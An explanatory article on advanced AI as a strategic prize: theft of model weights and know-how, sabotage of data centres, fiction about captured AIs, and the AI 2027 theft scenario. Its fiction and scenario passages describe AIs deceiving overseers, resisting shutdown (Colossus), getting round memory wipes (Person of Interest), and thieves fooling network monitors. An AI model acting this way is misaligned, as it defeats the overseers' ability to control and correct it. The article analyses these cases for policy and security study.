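# Capture, copying and destruction of advanced AI as a strategic prize

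## What can be taken, copied or destroyed in an AI system

Military planners, intelligence services and storytellers often treat an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a strategic prize. One side has it, and another tries to seize, copy or destroy it in time. Whoever ends up holding the system must then decide whether to exploit it or shut it down. In these accounts, the prize tends to be a single object, like a warhead.

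An AI system in 2026 consists of a large file of numbers, the machines that run the file, the unpublished know-how behind it, the people who have that know-how, and the training data. An attacker reaches each of these by a different route, and success against one may leave the rest untouched. The leading systems also belong to companies rather than states, so AI systems resemble warheads only loosely.

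### The parts of the system

Most of the worry about theft concerns a model's weights. The models behind today's chatbots are very large mathematical functions, and the weights are the numbers in them that training repeatedly adjusts to improve the output. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief would target the weights first because they contain the results of nearly everything expensive in making a model. RAND cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who wants to reproduce such weights from scratch has to find the money, data and methods again. A thief who has the weights needs only the hardware to run the model, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's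 architecture, which is the arrangement into which the numbers fit. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest existing capability, take up terabytes. Their size helps defenders somewhat, because a transfer that large is easier to notice than one of a few pages of text.

Compute usually means the chips, power and data centres needed to train and run a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, also includes the management software. Compute is the bulkiest part of an AI system. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* puts the power draw of the Stargate complex in Abilene, Texas, at about 295 megawatts. A single rack of AI chips uses between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and above 100 kilowatts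 it needs liquid cooling, which older data centres cannot supply without being rebuilt. Anyone who stole a large number of chips would still need a site that could power and cool them.

Know-how can also be taken. In *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes of "algorithmic secrets", meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train a model, as opposed to the trained model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to its study of weights, uses the word "insights" instead and includes techniques that make a finished model run cheaply. It also reports that the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a rival whose methods are two years out of date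 needs about eight times as much compute for the same result.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has been cited as an example of methods substituting for hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with roughly a tenth of the compute and budget. The saving looks smaller when other spending is included. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run excluded earlier research, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

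Know-how of this kind can leave a company through its staff. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of most current language models' design, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

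Training data is less worth stealing, because a rival can often assemble something similar. RAND notes that developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. The methods for cleaning and selecting the data, however, belong among a developer's secrets.

The table sets each component against the three acts. Taking means that the owner loses the thing, copying that the owner keeps it.

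| Component | Taking | Copying | Destroying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Rare: the thief would also have to delete every copy the owner has | Copy the file, or imitate the model from its answers | Erase or corrupt every copy, backups included |
| Compute | Seize chips or occupy a data centre | Impossible; a rival must buy or build its own | Bomb the site, cut its power or water, sabotage it by cyberattack or through suppliers |
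| Algorithmic secrets | Hardly possible, since the owner's staff still know them | Steal code and documents, eavesdrop, hire insiders | Hardly possible once several people know them |
| Staff | Recruit or detain them | Impossible, though they can pass on what they know | Kill them or drive them out |
| Training data | Rare, as with weights | Copy the collection, or gather its public part afresh | Erase it; the owner can gather the public part again |

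### Copying and capture

Copying a model, unlike capturing a ship, leaves the victim with the original. The victim can still run it, sell access to it and train its successor, and may not know for some time that it has been copied. But the victim loses exclusivity, which can be very valuable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a successful theft could erase years of technological advantage, and *CloakLM* (2026), a study of protecting models in service, observes that a competitor could offer the stolen model to customers at negligible extra cost. The victim also cannot undo the theft, because recovering one disk from the thief does not rule out copies on others. RAND knew in 2024 of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly.

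Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, without any research, but a thief who has only the weights may soon fall behind as the victim finishes a newer model. A stolen training method, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it, confers the capacity to build frontier AI and carries over from one generation of models to the next. Stealing weights can also expose some training methods, since weights can reveal part of how they were produced.

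A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". Brundage doubts that a company can defend against this without making its product less useful. Such a defence is difficult because the copier collects the same answers that customers pay for.

### Destroying a building and destroying a model

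Chips and cooling plants are as breakable as other industrial equipment. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. Besides bombing, it lists cyberattacks, interference in space, attacks on weak points in the supply chain, and propaganda that feeds local resentment of the power and water projects that data centres need.

Whether a model survives the destruction of a data centre depends on what the centre was used for. *CloakLM* distinguishes training, which tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tight control, from inference, the everyday running of a finished model. Inference is spread over rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites, and the same weights serve millions of requests without changing. Bombing one of these sites removes capacity, but the others keep running. A strike on a training cluster would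 do more damage, since the developer may have no second cluster of that size. But Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that the developer could rebuild or move the training to other facilities. The strike would then delay training for a period that depends on spare chips, available power and whether the staff survived.

A new model that hasn't been released comes closest to the single object that characters in fiction try to capture or destroy. RAND advises developers to keep all copies of their weights on a limited number of guarded and monitored systems. This is a sensible precaution against theft, but it also leaves fewer copies for a saboteur to find.

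### Why a rival might act first

Fear of a decisive strategic advantage raises the stakes of capturing, copying or destroying AI systems. The term means a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who first explicitly defined the term in 2014, meant complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as a state securing its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and sustaining that position indefinitely. Proposed routes to such an advantage include new weapons, devastating cyberattacks, and a compounding effect in research that turns a small head start into a large one.

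Experts dispute whether any of this could work against a nuclear power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says the leader would have to undermine the other side's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation, and Patell and Guest think it far from clear that anyone could. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that very advanced AI might give dominance over rivals who have only today's systems, but not over rivals who are slightly behind. If that is right, theft would help the weaker side. Wildeford and Delaney make this point about China, which could use stolen models to stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind.

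A government that believes a rival is about to pull decisively ahead has to resist before that happens, because it will have no means of resisting afterwards. Promises will not reassure it much, because an aggressive state could feign restraint until it had the advantage and then break its word. Patell and Guest devote much of their paper to this problem. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states in this position to turn to preventive sabotage, damaging a rival's AI project before it yields such an advantage. States may do this even if their belief is mistaken or the project is not run by a government. Patell and Guest cite Chinese military researchers who saw the abilities of DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

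Uncertainty weakens the case for a preventive attack. That case requires that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to gain it, and that the leader wants to use it to threaten the rival's survival. A government that gave each of these even odds, and treated them as independent, would put the danger at one in eight. That is still high for a threat to national survival, but an attack would create its own risk of nuclear war whether or not all three conditions held.

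### Exploit or shut down

Whoever holds a powerful AI system must still decide what to do with it. The system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if a state uses such a system to seek a decisive advantage, the system may seize power for itself. Shutting it down avoids that danger but gives up the lead, perhaps to someone less careful.

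*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first holder's dilemma with a scenario. A company's new model speeds up its AI research tenfold. Tests suggest that the model will soon be able to deceive its overseers reliably, and the company is unsure of its safeguards. The managers still use the model internally because they fear that an incautious competitor would otherwise build something similar and overtake them. Hendrycks and colleagues see the same pressure between states, and add that shutting the system down becomes more disruptive as more activity depends on it.

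A captor deciding whether to run or shut down a stolen model has less information than the original holder. It has the weights, but may not have the test results or the engineers who know the model's faults. Shutting down either copy leaves the other running, and if the original holder shuts down its copy, the captor's runs without competition. Stopping the system after a theft therefore takes an agreement between adversaries, whereas one party could have stopped it before. Wasil and colleagues want strong protection in place before sufficiently capable models exist, because a theft could badly weaken a government's ability to respond to an emergency.

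### Four assumptions

The idea of AI as a prize rests on four assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold:

1. There is only one copy.
2. Whoever holds it can steer it.
3. An attacker can destroy it.
4. Its holder can keep it secret.

Copies and sites can in principle be counted, but it is harder to judge how well a captor could steer a stolen model. *AI Security Priorities* cites research in which a small amount of further training removed a model's safeguards and left its abilities intact. A thief with the weights can do this at leisure. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that if the weights are stolen, the people giving Claude instructions are no longer legitimate, and Claude has no duty to support their attempts to oversee or correct it. Further training can presumably remove this disposition too, so the provision expresses Anthropic's intent more than it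 secures the model. However, the research on safeguards concerns refusals, and removing those is a narrower task than making a model reliably serve a captor's purposes.

The holder of an AI system may want to hide its contents or its existence. Outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from its answers, its speed and published test results. A company that sells access to its model over the internet also cannot isolate it completely. This makes it harder to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels, which rank defences by how capable an attacker they can stop. Hiding a whole project is difficult while training needs buildings that draw as much power as the one in Abilene. Wildeford and Delaney think that underground sites, or training spread over many smaller ones, could change this, and a rival would then have to guess how far the project had got.

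## Novels, films and television about seizing or destroying an AI

Novelists and screenwriters wrote about the theft and capture of thinking machines decades before anyone had built one worth stealing. Their plots are evidence of what people find easy to imagine, not of how AI systems behave. Two American presidents had recently watched such a film when they made decisions about real computers. Six stories from 1961 to 2025 cover most of the variations. In each, somebody holds an AI that somebody else wants to take, control or destroy, and the plot relies on some of the four assumptions about a prize and violates others.

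### Two fugitives

Iain M. Banks's novel *Consider Phlebas* (1987) comes closest to the military idea of a prize. The Culture, a galactic society whose most powerful members are artificial intelligences called Minds, is at war with the Idiran Empire. The Idirans destroy a Culture ship in an ambush, but its Mind escapes to Schar's World, a dead planet that a godlike species keeps as a monument and closes to both sides. The Idirans send Horza, a shape-changing mercenary, after it because he once worked on the planet as a steward and might get past its guardians. Horza despises the Culture for letting machines run its affairs. Balveda, a Culture agent, tries to stop him.

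The hunt ends in tunnels under the planet, where an extinct people once moved nuclear missiles by train. Two Idiran soldiers have got there first. They do not know that Horza is on their side, and the fighting kills them and almost everyone in his party. Horza finds the Mind hiding in a train's reactor car, but dies of his wounds soon afterwards. Balveda survives, and the Culture recovers the Mind, which becomes a new ship and takes Horza's name.

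Nobody in the novel finds out whether the Idirans could have made a captured Mind work for them. The Mind is one of many, so losing it would not have disarmed the Culture. Banks said in a 1994 interview that he was reacting against the cliché of the lone protagonist who settles the fate of civilisations, and he closed the book with an account of what happened after the war, to ask what it had all been for. The Culture is colder about a second prize, the huge artificial world Vavatch, which it evacuates and destroys to keep it out of Idiran hands. A developer about to lose a data centre to an invader could also destroy it first.

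In *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), Mamoru Oshii's animated film of a manga by Masamune Shirow, an AI's own maker tries to recapture it. Section 6, a secretive Japanese agency working with the foreign ministry, has created a program called Project 2501 for covert political work. The police know it as the Puppet Master, a hacker that takes over people's computerised brains. The program has become conscious while roaming the networks. Section 6 traps it in an artificial body, but the body escapes and a truck runs it over. The wreck ends up with Section 9, a rival security agency. When the head of Section 6 arrives with a permit to collect it, the program wakes, declares itself a living being and asks for political asylum.

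Section 6 steals the body, and Major Motoko Kusanagi of Section 9 goes after it. By the time she has linked her brain to the program's, Section 6 has given up on recovery and sent snipers to destroy both of them, because either could expose the project. The snipers hit the program's body, but the program has already merged with Kusanagi, and the combined mind survives in her head. The ministry has lost its weapon and failed to remove the risk of exposure. The film also contains an argument about copying that most later stories lack. The Puppet Master could duplicate itself, but it says it wants offspring that differ from it, because a single virus might wipe out a whole set of identical copies.

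### A duplicate abroad

The BBC serial *A for Andromeda* (1961), by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the television writer John Elliot, is the oldest of the six stories and best anticipates the theft of an AI model. A British radio telescope picks up a signal from the Andromeda galaxy. John Fleming, one of the telescope's designers, works out that the signal contains instructions for building an advanced computer, a program to run on it and data for it to process. The government builds the machine at a military base in Scotland. The machine supplies instructions for making first living cells and then a human being, Andromeda, who designs missiles that let Britain shoot down a foreign power's weapons passing overhead. Ministers want to use her for defence and industry. Fleming believes the machine means to subjugate humanity and keeps demanding that they stop.

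Fleming eventually destroys the computer with an axe. Andromeda, freed from its influence, burns the copies of the original message. By then the transmission from space has ended, so nobody can record it again. Hoyle and Elliot treated destruction more thoroughly than most later writers by eliminating the hardware, the backups and the source.

Destroying the machine in Scotland with an axe does not end the threat, because Fleming's colleague Dennis Bridger had already been selling the project's secrets to an international conglomerate, which the writers named Intel some years before the chip maker existed. In the sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough* (1962), the conglomerate kidnaps Fleming, Andromeda and the biologist Madeleine Dawnay and takes them to Azaran, a small Middle Eastern country, where it has built a duplicate of the machine.

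The kidnapping is as realistic as the leak, because a conglomerate with a working copy still needs the people who understand it. A thief who had a model's weights but none of its engineers would be in the same position. After spending the first serial trying to wreck the original, Fleming ends by finding a way to bring the duplicate under human control. An average of 9.6 million people watched the first serial. Copied machines then largely disappeared from popular drama about AI, although they have returned in forecasting scenarios such as *AI 2027*.

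### Machines that their owners cannot stop

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Joseph Sargent's film of it, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), begin with the American government irrevocably giving control of its nuclear weapons to a computer designed by Charles Forbin. The computer sits deep inside the Rocky Mountains, and in the film it has its own reactor and a radioactive moat. The president announces that an unemotional and impregnable machine will make the world safer.

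Colossus's first message in the film warns that another system exists, a Soviet one called Guardian. The CIA had noticed a large Soviet defence project but hadn't learned what it was. Both states had kept their systems secret from each other, but each machine detects the other within moments. The two computers ask for a link, and the leaders agree, the president partly because he hopes to learn what Guardian can do. Soon the machines are exchanging mathematics that no human can follow. The leaders fear for their military secrets and cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country, and the leaders restore the link.

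The attempts to resist or shut down Colossus fail. Forbin tries to confer privately with his Soviet counterpart, and the machines have the counterpart killed. In the film, programmers feed Colossus a modified test routine meant to overload it, and it has them shot. The most sensible plan is the governments' attempt to disarm the missiles under cover of maintenance, since the weapons are the machines' only means of coercing people. Colossus watches them do it and then sets off warheads to punish them. The film ends with Forbin swearing that he will "never" come to love his new ruler, while Jones's novel ends with the same word as a question.

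In *Colossus*, a Soviet spy works on Forbin's staff, but neither side steals anything important. The rivalry ends because the two sides' machines combine, and American precautions against a Soviet attack then work against the Americans. A data centre built to survive sabotage would pose a milder form of the same problem for anyone who later wanted to stop it. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the American, Soviet and Chinese war computers join into one mind, which kills everyone on Earth except five people it keeps to torture.

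In *Person of Interest*, which ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016, a reclusive billionaire named Harold Finch has built a surveillance AI called the Machine for the US government to detect terrorist plots. Finch does not trust the government, so he seals the system before handing it over. Officials receive only the identity number of someone involved in a plot, and cannot search the Machine's data or give it other work. Finch does not entirely trust the Machine either, and has set it to erase its memories every night. The Machine gets around this by founding a company whose clerks type its memories back in from printouts. When Finch and several factions reach the site where the government housed the Machine, they find the hall empty because the Machine has had itself moved.

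The rival system, Samaritan, has no such seal. The government had funded it and then dropped it. A private company, Decima, steals the surviving drives, and its head, John Greer, stages a terrorist attack to persuade Washington to connect Samaritan to the national surveillance feeds. Greer does not intend to control Samaritan, and when it starts up and asks for commands, he asks what it commands of him.

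An AI is harder to destroy in *Person of Interest* than in almost any film. Samaritan traces the Machine to the electricity grid and attacks it there, but Finch's group saves a compressed version on memory chips in a briefcase. In the penultimate episode, Finch releases a virus that attacks both systems. Samaritan can still get a copy of itself to a satellite, so in the finale the group has to send a copy of the Machine after it. The Machine's copy wins, and the Machine later resumes its work. Over 103 episodes, the writers had time to let an AI escape, split and come back, which a feature film can seldom do.

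### The Entity and its key

The two most recent *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), presented the choice between controlling and destroying an AI to a far larger audience than the film of *Colossus* had. Each took more than $570 million at the box office, compared with about $309,000 for *Colossus*.

The Entity, an AI, begins as an American cyber weapon. Its trial run is to sabotage the *Sevastopol*, a new Russian stealth submarine, but it goes rogue. It deceives the crew into sinking their own vessel with a torpedo and disappears into the world's computer networks, from which it can manipulate defence, intelligence and financial systems. The Entity's source code is still in the wreck, in a chamber that opens with a two-piece, cross-shaped key. The world's powers compete for the key because they hope it will let them control the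 Entity. Only Denlinger, the American director of national intelligence, knows what the key opens.

The films' characters disagree about what to do with the Entity. Eugene Kittridge, the director of the CIA, wants it for the United States and offers $100 million for the key. Ethan Hunt, the agent played by Tom Cruise, wants it destroyed and will not hand the key to any government, including his own. Denlinger tries to form an alliance with it, but Gabriel, an assassin who serves the Entity in the first film, kills him on its behalf so that nobody else can learn where the code lies. The Entity discards Gabriel after he loses the key, and in the second film he tries to take control of it.

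*The Final Reckoning* opens two months later. The Entity is taking over the nuclear weapons of one country after another, helped by a cult that wants the world to end. President Erika Sloane orders Hunt to surrender the key. He refuses, but persuades her, over Kittridge's objections, to let him find the submarine. His friend Luther Stickell has written malware called the Poison Pill that can attack the Entity, but it has to be put into the Podkova, the module that holds the source code. The Entity needs access to a digital bunker in South Africa to survive the war it is about to start. Hunt plans to catch it on the way in and divert it into a removable drive.

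Hunt retrieves the Podkova from the wreck. Gabriel steals the Poison Pill and brings a nuclear bomb to the bunker. Kittridge arrives with armed agents, still hoping to take the Entity for the CIA, and a gunfight breaks out. In the United States, Sloane refuses to order a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Hunt takes the Poison Pill back from Gabriel in mid-air and connects it to the Podkova as he parachutes down. The thief Grace, now his ally, traps the Entity on the drive an instant before the missiles launch. Hunt gives Kittridge the ruined Podkova. In the final scene, Grace gives Hunt the drive.

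Hunt insisted on destroying the AI, but he ends up as its sole custodian, answerable to no one. The film presents this as a happy outcome, which works only because viewers have spent eight films learning to trust him. A government could not adopt "give it to the most honourable person available" as a policy, and the drive holding the AI remains a prize for anyone who finds out who has it.

The technical premise also differs from present-day AI. A language model's source code is short and useless by itself, since its abilities are in the weights. Seizing an old copy from a wreck also wouldn't give anyone command of a copy running elsewhere. *The Final Reckoning* partly fixes this second problem by requiring malware as well as the module, so that having the original helps someone build an attack on the runaway version. Similarly, researchers who have a real model's weights can search systematically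 for inputs that defeat its safeguards, and some of those inputs also work on other models.

The screenwriters faced the same difficulty as Hoyle and Elliot. An AI spread across the world's networks has no single location where a hero can fight it, so the script gives the Entity a reason to gather itself in the bunker at a known hour.

### How the stories treat the four assumptions

| Work | Is there one copy? | Can the holder steer it? | Can someone destroy it? | Can its holder keep it secret? |
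|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consider Phlebas* | One stranded Mind, but the Culture has many others | Untested: the Idirans never get hold of it | Probably: it had to flee when its ship was lost | Both sides know the planet, but not the hiding place |
| *Ghost in the Shell* | One, by the program's own preference | No: it defects from its makers | Its body, yes; its mind survives by merging | No: a rival agency uncovers the project |
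| *A for Andromeda* and sequel | No: a conglomerate builds a duplicate | Not at first; Fleming eventually finds a way | The British machine, but not the leaked design | No: an insider sells it |
| *Colossus* | Two machines, which combine | No | No: every attempt fails | No: the machine exposes its Soviet counterpart |
| *Person of Interest* | Two systems, each able to copy itself | Finch persuades the Machine; Samaritan directs its captors | Samaritan in the end, after someone chases down its last copy | From the public for years, but not from rivals |
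| *Mission: Impossible* | The Entity is everywhere, then on one drive | No; the final holder does not try | Possibly: Hunt traps it instead | One official knows where the code is, and dies |

The stories differ in how they portray AI as a controllable object. For as long as writers have told such stories, they have doubted that a captured AI would serve its captor. Hardly any captor gets useful and lasting service from the system, and the attempt to get it usually drives the plot. Secrets rarely last either, although that may only be because a secret nobody discovers makes a poor plot. The idea that an AI exists in a single copy remains much more common, above all in films.

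### Why drama prefers one copy and a key

The characters in *Dead Reckoning* fight over a physical key, which the audience can see change hands. Grace steals half of it from Hunt, sells the whole key to Kittridge and picks his pocket to get it back. Gabriel then takes it from her, and Hunt steals it from Gabriel during a fight on the roof of a train. Each theft changes who is winning. If the key were a computer file, almost everyone on the train would still have a copy at the end, and they would have no reason to fight.

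Copying is hard to dramatise because the victim still has the original, so a camera can't show anything missing and there is nobody to chase. *A for Andromeda* handles this problem by saving the copy as a surprise for a sequel and having the conglomerate kidnap the heroes so that they can see it. Screenwriters have also long built plots around objects whose nature hardly matters. In the third *Mission: Impossible* film (2006), Hunt chases the Rabbit's Foot without anyone explaining what it is, and *The Final Reckoning* identifies it as the forerunner of the Podkova.

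A single copy also lets one person seize or destroy the AI. If the Entity had backups in fifty countries, Hunt would have to reach every one or rely on an international agreement. Bostrom warns of "good story bias", the tendency to mistake scenarios that would make an entertaining plot for likely ones. A lone inventor simplifies the plot in a similar way. In films such as *Ex Machina* (2014), a single isolated genius builds the AI, so the knowledge of how to build it can die with one person, whereas at a company with thousands of employees it would survive.

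Films need a countdown and somebody with a hand on the switch, so they compress the decision to run or stop a powerful system into a last-minute choice. A real decision would probably take weeks of meetings, test results and legal advice, with a deadline that kept moving. Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) avoids the choice altogether. Its AI, Mike, helps a lunar colony win independence and would have been an awkward power to leave in place afterwards, but an explosion removes his personality and leaves an obedient ordinary computer.

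In some novels, a whole society decides to get rid of its machines. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a cautious people ban machinery altogether after reasoning about how far it might develop. Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, which began in 1965, take place long after a revolt against thinking machines, when making another is punishable by death. Both writers set the decisive moment far in the past, so they need not depict it. Both understood that destroying the existing machines would achieve little unless somebody also stopped people from building more. *Person of Interest* and the Andromeda serials make a similar point, since in both the second system matters more than the first. None of these works depends on a key, and someone planning for the theft of a real model could learn most from them.

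### Two screenings at Camp David

Claims that fiction shapes AI policy rely heavily on films that two presidents watched at Camp David, the presidential retreat. The better-supported case is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenage hacker breaks into an American missile-command computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the weekend it came out. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls it one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. Reagan brought the film up with officials a few days later and had his advisers look into whether such a break-in could happen. General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported back that "the problem is much worse than you think," according to FindLaw.

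The inquiry led to NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers, which Reagan signed in 1984. The account of how the president's question led to the directive is fairly complete, but the retellings all draw on one book, the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*. The Modern War Institute at West Point reported the story from a talk Kaplan gave there, in which he traced the whole history of cyber warfare back to Reagan's viewing of the film.

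The film also owed more to experts than the anecdote suggests. Its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, worried that their plot was far-fetched and took it to Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned in 1967 that a network is only as secure as its weakest part. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, Ware assured them that the danger was real. FindLaw adds that a small group of scientists had worried about such break-ins since the earliest days of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and that American intelligence was already exploiting similar holes in Russian and Chinese systems. Ware's warning thus reached the president through the film, sixteen years after he first gave it.

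The second screening, which people now cite about AI, took place at Camp David, where President Joe Biden relaxed one weekend by watching *Dead Reckoning* with Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about." The Associated Press described the screening in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), its report on the order Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and told agencies to write standards and guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

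Other outlets gave this much more weight. In *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that the Entity "helped inspire" the order. Their article also gives reasons to doubt this: the order was months in the making, Biden was impressed and alarmed by the technology before he saw the film, and nobody had established when he saw it. The film opened on 12 July.

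In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who has also written a book about zombies and international relations, traced how the anecdote grew. He collected headlines from *Deadline*, *People*, *The Times* of London and others, several of which implied that the film had prompted the order. He found that none of the articles added any information about the order to what the Associated Press had reported. The film takes up a few lines of the AP report, and the rest describes two meetings of Biden's science advisers and two of the cabinet on AI, along with sessions with technology executives and civil society groups. Reed also described Biden's reaction to fake images of himself and his dog, and to software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Drezner suspects, though he admits this is speculation, that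 these demonstrations impressed Biden more than the film did, and that the film impressed Reed.

The content of the order supports his scepticism. Its provisions on test results, discrimination, privacy and workers have no counterpart in the film, whose plot concerns a submarine and a key. The order did require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their weights from theft, which is related to the film's theme. But security specialists had been urging such protection independently, and Reed did not connect the requirement with the film. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

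Neither anecdote shows what would have happened without the film, and Biden would most likely have signed much the same order anyway. The anecdotes are also a biased sample, because presidents watch many films and reporters have no reason to mention the ones that changed nothing. Aides may have their own reasons for telling such stories. As Drezner notes, readers know far more about a *Mission: Impossible* film than about AI, which makes the film an easy way to explain a dry document. The Reagan case is stronger evidence because he asked a specific question that somebody then investigated, though the film still had more effect on when the government acted than on what the experts told it.

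### What research on AI stories has measured

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, made a broader claim than either anecdote on the day Biden signed the order, arguing that years of frightening films have tilted the whole debate. Mahoning Matters' *‘Ambitious’ plan to regulate AI is unveiled by Biden* (2023) quotes his view that "dystopian narratives" and "worst-case scenarios" have largely driven AI policy. Thierer offered this causal claim as a criticism of the order, without measuring anything. Some AI researchers share his irritation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, has complained that the *Terminator* films misrepresent how AI systems are built. His complaint is about accuracy and is hardly a general dismissal of the fears, since he has become one of the most prominent voices warning of catastrophic risks from AI.

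Scholars have studied these stories more carefully than their effects. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge sorted hopeful portrayals of AI into four themes: immortality, ease, gratification and dominance (the power to protect oneself or rule over others). They paired each hope with a fear that grows out of it, matching dominance with an uprising by the machines. That pairing closely fits stories about AI as a strategic prize. In *Colossus*, a government that wants a perfect defence ends up ruled by the machine, and in *Dead Reckoning* a cyber weapon turns on the people who launched it. The pairing also helps explain why successful capture is so rare in fiction, since a writer who begins with the wish to dominate already has an ending in the machines' revolt.

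Cave, Dihal and two colleagues later studied 142 influential films about AI made between 1920 and 2020. They found that only 9 of the 116 AI creators in the films were women, and that films tend to present creators as lone geniuses or tie them to the military or large corporations. The military creators are the most likely to produce something a rival state would want. The lone geniuses matter more to the assumption that only one copy of an AI exists, because a viewer who pictures one inventor will find it natural to picture one machine.

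Evidence on how specialists use fiction weighs against Thierer's claim, at least among engineers. The robotics researcher Omar Mubin and colleagues counted how often engineering papers mentioned 21 famous fictional robots. Of 121 mentions, 60 were utopian in tone, 40 neutral and 21 dystopian. WALL-E, the friendly rubbish collector of the 2008 Pixar film, had 20 mentions and the Terminator had 2. Mubin and colleagues suspected that engineers avoid the darker examples because they are uneasy about them or unaware of them, so the count may reflect professional manners more than belief. Legislators and generals might well choose different examples. Counting the references in their speeches and committee hearings, and comparing the dates with those of their later actions, would test Thierer's claim better than the events at Camp David do.

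## Forecasting scenarios about stolen and misaligned models

A forecasting scenario is a story about the future that its writers want people to check against events. They start from the present and move forward in dated steps, choosing at each step what they think would most likely follow. A scenario connects dozens of claims to show how one might lead to the next, whereas an ordinary prediction gives a probability for a single claim, such as that a state will steal a leading AI model before 2030.

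The best-known scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a rougher scenario in 2021 that correctly anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He calls this kind of forecasting "an elegant, convenient way to communicate your view to other people" in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The group wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play a crisis through discussion. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

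Detail makes a scenario easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole. If ten steps each had an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten happening would be about 11%. The group chose 2027 because it was the year they considered most likely for AI to match humans in all areas, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back by a year and a half their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers.

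The group was also trying, in part, to tell a good story. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of its five members, rewrote the text to make it engaging. The group added a second ending to show a more hopeful outcome, and found it harder to write because they had to reach a good result from a bad starting point.

### How China steals Agent-2

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its defences. China's leaders must decide whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one that may be harder to steal. They decide to wait. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its research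 into better algorithms, and China steals it in February.

The thieves use an insider's credentials and obtain the keys that encrypt the weights. They take the file in small pieces from about 25 servers, and the active part of the operation lasts less than two hours. An Agent-1 program that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House.

This discovery is one of the less certain steps in the plot. In a technical note on the same theft, the thieves fool the live monitoring or switch it off. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, reports a small poll in which participants in a security workshop gave the American government a 47% chance of learning of such a theft within a month. Dean adjusted this upwards and had the government find out in time. Most of America's next actions depend on that choice, since a government that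 had not noticed the theft would have had no reason to retaliate.

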